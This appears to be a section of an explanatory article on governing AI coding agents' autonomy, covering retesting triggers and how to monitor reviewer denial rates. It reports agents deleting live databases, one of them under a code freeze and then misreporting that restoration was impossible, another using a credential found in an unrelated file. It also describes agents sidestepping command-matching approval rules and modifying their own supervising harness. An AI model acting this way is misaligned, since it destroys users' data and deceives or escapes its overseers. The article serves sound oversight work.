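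Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. An average can hide a weakness in rare situations such as a freeway closure. California acted on the particular failure before anyone was hurt and left the rest of the service alone.

The same approach would suit a coding agent. If a new model version starts deleting colleagues' branches, the developer could require approval for every deletion on a server and still let the agent edit files and run tests. In Claude Code, a company can do this with a rule that makes the tool ask for approval before running matching commands, even in auto mode. Such rules match a command as written, so an agent might get the same result with a different command.

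The big difference is who decides how much autonomy to allow. A state regulator could order Waymo off the freeways, but for coding agents, the developer that sells the product or the company that uses it normally decides.

### Two deleted databases

Incidents at two small companies show what vendors change after an agent does serious damage. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a company that hosts software projects. Lemkin reported that the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, while under instructions to change nothing. It also wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

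Public accounts attribute the failure to Replit and don't establish which model version was running. They are clearer about the setting that mattered, the freeze, which existed only as an instruction in the conversation. Nothing in the harness enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, make restoring easier, and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change code.

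According to Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live customer data in April 2026. The agent was working in Cursor, another company's coding product, on a routine task in a test environment. After a problem with login details, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the data at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The deletion, which Crane said took nine seconds, also erased the backups.

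Crane also said that the project's written rules forbade destructive actions that nobody had requested. The approval settings Cursor was using are less clear. Railway later recovered the data, and it now delays deletions in the part of its interface that had deleted volumes immediately.

Both responses left the models' autonomy largely unchanged and made it harder for an agent to cause permanent damage. That is often the better fix, because delaying deletions protects against every model and against people too, but it doesn't help at hosting providers that lack the delay. Opus 4.6 remained eligible for auto mode on Anthropic's own API. Cursor's harness is different, and the incident didn't involve Anthropic's reviewer, which has a rule against searching for other credentials after a login error. Still, the incident was evidence of how the model tends to behave, and Anthropic hasn't said publicly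 whether it reconsidered the model's eligibility.

### When to test again

Four kinds of change should prompt new tests, even if the product's name and settings stay the same. All four occurred in Claude Code in 2026.

| Change | Example | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New agent model | Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 arrived within six weeks | Overreach and prompt injection, then complete runs with the reviewer on |
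| New reviewer model | Users gained a setting for choosing the reviewer on 16 October | Recorded good and bad actions, to compare miss and false-block rates |
| New tools | On 1 October, Anthropic let plugins, called mods, change deeper parts of Claude Code | Prompt injection through the new tool, and a check of which new actions skip review |
| Changed rules | The reviewer now allows pushes to a project's main branch | Recorded actions that the old and new rules treat differently, then complete runs |

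In March, Anthropic listed pushing directly to the main branch among the things its reviewer should block. Its current documentation allows pushes to any branch of the project, including main, subject to other rules on what the push contains. The change may be reasonable, since many small teams push directly to main and the server can enforce its own limits. But it widened the autonomy of every eligible model at once, and the miss rates from March were measured under the earlier policy.

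Tools can widen autonomy just as quietly. Since 9 November, mods that Claude writes have turned on in auto mode without user approval. The reviewer should see the code first, because Claude Code sends writes to its mods folder for review. Even so, an agent can now change the harness that supervises it without human involvement, and tests from before October couldn't have covered that.

Small changes in wording can matter too. One release included a message telling the agent that a denial covers the outcome and not only the exact command, which should discourage workarounds. Anthropic removed the message on 7 October without saying why. Such a change alters what the agent does after a block, so the developer needs complete runs to see its effect, which replaying recorded actions wouldn't show.

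Releases are too frequent to repeat every test for every version. A practical compromise is to replay a fixed set of recorded actions with each release and do complete runs only for the four changes above.

### What to watch in use

Trębacz and colleagues list what OpenAI monitors in Auto-review after release: how often the agent asks to leave the sandbox, how often the reviewer approves or rejects, how much delay it adds, how often users override it, and which commands it flags most. Of the 10,000 actions in their snapshot, 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. After four denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

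Three stops instead of 720 is a large gain in convenience. As evidence of safety, a denial rate of about 1% is ambiguous, because very different situations would produce the same seven denials:

- The agent made seven harmful requests and the reviewer caught them all.
- The agent made 70 harmful requests and the reviewer missed 63.
- The agent made no harmful requests and all seven denials were false alarms.

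A falling rate is no easier to interpret. A new model may be making fewer bad requests, or subtler ones that the reviewer misses. It may also be doing more of its damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check. A rising rate could come from a worse agent, a stricter reviewer or a team that has moved to riskier work.

To tell these situations apart, someone has to label a random sample of the approved actions as well as the denied ones. The sample has to be large, because even if 300 randomly chosen approvals contain nothing harmful, the true share of harmful approvals could still be about 1%, or 7 of the 713 in the snapshot. Planted test actions measure the miss rate more directly.

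Companies that use Claude Code have been able to collect better data for this since 15 October, when Anthropic added the reviewer's verdict and the permission mode to the logs that customers can export. An optional setting also records which built-in rule a block matched. Several other signals are worth tracking by model version:

- Users approving an action after the reviewer blocked it. This usually points to false blocks, but it may also show people clicking through.
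- Sessions that fall back to prompts, and actions for which the reviewer gives no verdict.
- People interrupting the agent, restoring files from backups or reporting damage. These can reveal harm that the reviewer allowed or never saw.
- Sessions in bypassPermissions. A rise may mean that auto mode has become too annoying to use.

A signal is useful only if the team has already decided how to respond to it. For the branch clean-up, a team might require human approval for server deletions again if the agent deletes the only copy of a colleague's work even once, and restore its autonomy only after a new round of tests. If users override more than half of the blocks in a week, the team might have someone read those cases and correct the reviewer's description of the company's servers, without changing the agent's permissions.
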